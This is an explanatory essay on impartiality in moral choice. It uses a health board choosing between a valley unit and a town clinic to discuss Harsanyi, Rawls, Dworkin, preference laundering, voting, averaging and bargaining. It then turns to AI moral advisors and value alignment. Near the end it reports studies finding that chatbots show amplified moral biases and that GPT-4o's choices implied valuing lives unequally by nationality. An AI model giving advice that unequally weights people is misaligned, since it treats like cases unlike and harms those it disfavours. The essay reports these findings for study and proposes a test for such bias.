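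The swap shows that her extra weight follows need and not place. It doesn't show that double is the right weight. If w is the weight she gives to a year for the worse-off, she prefers the clinic when

60w > 100,

which means when w is more than about 1.67. Someone who agreed with her principle but multiplied by 1.5 would get 90 against 100 and choose the valley. No census or rule of logic can tell them which number to use.

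A member who counts every year equally may object that a member who favors people with few healthy years isn't impartial. She can answer that those people have a stronger claim to the next healthy year, so the interests are not equal. The dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls showed that giving people equal weight does not by itself determine how to combine their gains. Defining impartiality strictly enough to exclude her principle would take a side in the dispute. Both verdicts, one for the valley and one for the town, therefore remain justified.

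### Should the board count spite?

The board has so far counted only healthy years. Suppose it counts the satisfaction of everything anyone wants. The town and the valley are old rivals, and 5,000 townspeople would enjoy seeing the valley lose. If each values that enjoyment about as much as a hundredth of a healthy year, together they add 50 to the clinic's total, and the clinic now leads 110 to 100.

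A board member could reach this result while meeting all four conditions. He has the right numbers, hates nobody, and gives each person's satisfaction equal weight. The conditions apply to him as the judge, not to the people whose wishes he adds up.

Bernard Williams used a more extreme case against utilitarianism, with a majority so prejudiced that they dislike even knowing that a small minority lives among them. Removing the minority might then increase total satisfaction. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because nobody's hatred is strong enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims. Chang answers that the hatred need not be that strong, because we can always imagine a larger majority. The board's case supports Chang, since 5,000 people with a very mild dislike are enough.

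Correcting people's preferences helps only a little. Harsanyi would count only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, and would exclude "spurious" ones, such as a compulsion to keep washing one's hands or a taste someone fakes because it is fashionable. But a townsman could know everything about the valley's patients, have no compulsion, and still be glad to see them lose.

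Harsanyi therefore added a separate rule in his 1982 essay to exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are a person's true preferences. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people. Someone who wishes others ill still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it and has no claim to be considered.

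Robert Goodin calls this sort of exclusion "laundering preferences". He proposes "input filters" that remove certain kinds of preference before anyone adds up the rest. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, he says people already launder some of the preferences they express when they make decisions together. He would ask politicians not to voice their constituents' perverse preferences in the legislature, although their votes could still reflect them.

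Goodin thinks majorities may accept such limits partly through "reciprocal forbearance", in which each group gives up acting on its spite if the others do the same. He admits that this doesn't explain why a majority would protect a minority whose forbearance it will never need. Protecting such a minority requires people to act on moral principle. The valley's residents may be such a minority if the townspeople always outnumber them.

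Someone still has to decide which preferences to launder. Ronald Dworkin proposed counting only "personal" preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and ignoring "external" preferences, which concern what other people get. Otherwise, he argued, the valley patients' chances would depend partly on how much others liked them, which he called a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences is undercounting, because it denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang eventually adopts Dworkin's distinction but rejects the double-counting argument for it. He says that counting external preferences looks like double counting only if we have already decided on other grounds that they should not count.

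Dworkin also argued that utilitarians can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less, because the wish contradicts their own premise that everyone's preferences count equally. Chang replies that neutrality is awkward here but not illogical, since a utilitarian can think a theory is false and still count the satisfaction of people who believe it. Dworkin's argument would also exclude too many preferences, because those of a follower of Rawls also rest on a rival theory.

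Dworkin's distinction excludes kindness as well as spite. If strangers in the next county hoped that the valley patients would recover, their goodwill would not count. Harsanyi's rule counts goodwill but excludes malice. This is closer to what most people would want, but it sorts preferences into good and bad. Giving malice a small weight instead of none doesn't avoid the problem. If the board counted it at a tenth of its strength, 50,000 spiteful people would have the same effect as 5,000 at full strength.

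*Palmore v. Sidoti*, a case that Chang cites, shows how far such an exclusion can go. A Florida court took a white girl away from her mother, who had married a black man, because it expected other people's prejudice to harm the child. The US Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1984, holding that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". The Florida court had counted a likely harm to the girl, which a fully informed judge would have to know about, rather than anyone's pleasure in segregation. The Supreme Court went further than Harsanyi's rule by refusing to let prejudice decide the case even through the harm it might do.

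The health board should ignore the townspeople's pleasure in seeing the valley lose, but it needs a moral reason to do so, such as that nobody is entitled to another person's loss just because they would enjoy it. Full information, sound inference and a calm mind don't provide that reason. Impartiality provides it only if we have already decided that this pleasure deserves no weight.

### Voting, averaging and bargaining

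Even after the board excludes spite, its two kinds of qualified member still disagree. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that people who want AI to follow human values should expect such disagreement. In his view, their task is to find a fair way for people who will go on disagreeing to choose principles, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into a machine. Even someone who discovered that theory could not convince everybody by evidence and reason alone, and so would have to impose it on them.

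One possibility is to find principles that people already accept for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising example. Rights against violence have the widest support, but they don't help a board choose between two useful health projects. A right to health care has less support and gives more guidance, but both groups of patients could appeal to it.

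Published codes of AI ethics have a related weakness. A review of 84 documents found that they were converging on five principles, including justice and fairness. Gabriel warns that people may agree on these words but disagree about what they require. Both qualified members could sign a code that calls for fairness, even if one takes it to mean that every healthy year counts the same and the other that the worse-off come first.

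Gabriel also suggests, tentatively, that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance might prioritise the worse-off, which would favour the clinic. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being any of the 70 patients, would prefer the valley unit.

If no shared principle decides the matter, the board can vote. Suppose three of its seven members count every year equally, two give double weight to gains for the worse-off, and two simply favour the town. If they all vote, the clinic wins by four to three. If the board first excludes the two who fail the role swap, the valley unit wins by three to two. The conditions can change the result even if they can't settle the dispute between the remaining members. This gives people a motive to disqualify their opponents, so the board should test everyone before anyone announces a verdict.

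Gabriel gives several reasons for voting on the principles an AI should follow. Groups often make better decisions this way, more people live under rules they have endorsed, and each person has an equal say. A vote can also make a decision legitimate, which gives the losers a reason to accept it but little reason to think they were wrong, especially if they lost by one vote.

Majority voting can also produce a cycle when there are more than two options. Suppose three members are considering a school nurse as well. The first ranks the valley first, then the clinic, then the nurse. The second ranks the clinic first, then the nurse, then the valley. The third ranks the nurse first, then the valley, then the clinic. Two of the three prefer the valley to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the nurse, and two prefer the nurse to the valley. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the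 order can choose the winner. Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a short list of mild requirements.

Averaging takes account of how strongly each member favours an option. Among the five qualified members, the clinic's average is (3 × 60 + 2 × 120) / 5 = 84, and the valley's is 100. But if the two who favour the worse-off tripled the value of gains to them instead of doubling it, the clinic's average would rise to 108 and the clinic would win. Members with more extreme principles therefore have more influence, which tempts everyone to exaggerate.

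The average also depends on how people write their principles down. Instead of tripling the gains of the worse-off, those two members could divide everyone else's gains by three. They would still think the clinic better by the same ratio, but the averages would now be 60 for the clinic and about 73 for the valley, so the valley would win. Averaging needs a common scale for different moral views, and it isn't clear that one exists.

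Bargaining doesn't need a common scale. Suppose the board could split the money and treat 10 town patients and 25 valley patients, half of each group. The two sides would value the possible deals as follows.

| Deal | Every year equal | Worse-off doubled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley only | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Half of each | 80 | 110 | 8,800 |
| Clinic only | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. If neither project gets any money without an agreement, the valley gets everything under his rule. Multiplying all of one side's numbers by ten would not change the ranking of deals.

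However, the result of a bargain depends heavily on what happens if the board can't agree. Suppose the clinic already has a contract and will go ahead unless the board agrees to change it. The members who favour the worse-off already have the result they value most, so they can refuse every offer. Bargaining therefore favours the side that would lose less if no agreement were reached, whether or not its principle is better.

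Bargaining is more attractive when people have many decisions to make together, because each side can give way on the questions it cares less about, as the members of Clara's parliament could. For a single choice between two projects, a vote among the qualified members is simpler and harder to manipulate.

AI developers also have to decide whose views to combine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which builds on Gabriel's work, favours principles that emerge from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. It warns that the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers may shape how the model treats users who are quite unlike those raters.

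### Machines as moral advisers

Before the board votes, someone has to find the outdated census and the false alarms. Giubilini and Savulescu proposed software for this kind of work. They call it an artificial moral advisor and model it on Firth's ideal observer. The user enters her moral principles, and the software gathers the facts and works out which option best fits those principles. Suppose she wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. The software would find out and tell her where to throw it. If she can't state her principles, it could infer them from her answers to questions about particular cases.

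The software avoids Firth's difficulty of defining relevance, because the user's values determine which facts are relevant. But its advice is then relative to those values, so it can't choose between the board's two qualified members. It would correct the numbers for both, then advise one to fund the valley unit and the other to fund the clinic. It would also count townspeople double for the member who told it to, since Giubilini and Savulescu say that it favours nobody "unless specifically instructed to do so".

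To prevent the worst uses, they would have a group of moral experts install basic "moral filters", such as one against advising anyone to kill or steal. They argue that liberal societies already enforce such limits without agreeing on whether morality is objective. That argument is a good defence of a ban on advising murder. A filter against bias would be harder to write, because it would have to block the member who doubles the town's years for the town's sake but allow the one who does so for the sake of the worse-off.

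Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that surprising advice would make people reconsider their principles. A utilitarian who learns that she should give half her income to charity might decide to give a third, or might stop being a utilitarian. So the same advice could lead one person to improve her conduct and another to lower her standards.

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggests that a machine could help play the part of Smith's spectator. A model could learn from a far wider range of human circumstances than one person sees in a lifetime. But Tomczak warns that a model trained only on our own society may amplify our mistakes. And if its judgment differs from ours, we may have no way to tell which is better justified.

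Researchers have since tested whether chatbots are as consistent and impartial as such proposals require. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several chatbots and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the chatbots had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Rewording a question could therefore reverse the chatbots' advice, which would violate the requirement to treat like cases alike.

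Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to impartiality in *Utility Engineering*. They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated which values would best explain the choices. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a trade would plainly fail to give people equal weight, and a perfectly consistent model could still make it. However, a model's choices in such a test may not match the advice it gives to someone who describes a real problem. Companies have also replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

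Before relying on a model, the health board could test it by submitting the same file many times, swapping only the names of the town and the valley in half of the copies. An impartial adviser would recommend the same group of patients under either name. If the model instead favored whichever group had a particular name, it would have the same fault as the member who counts townspeople double.
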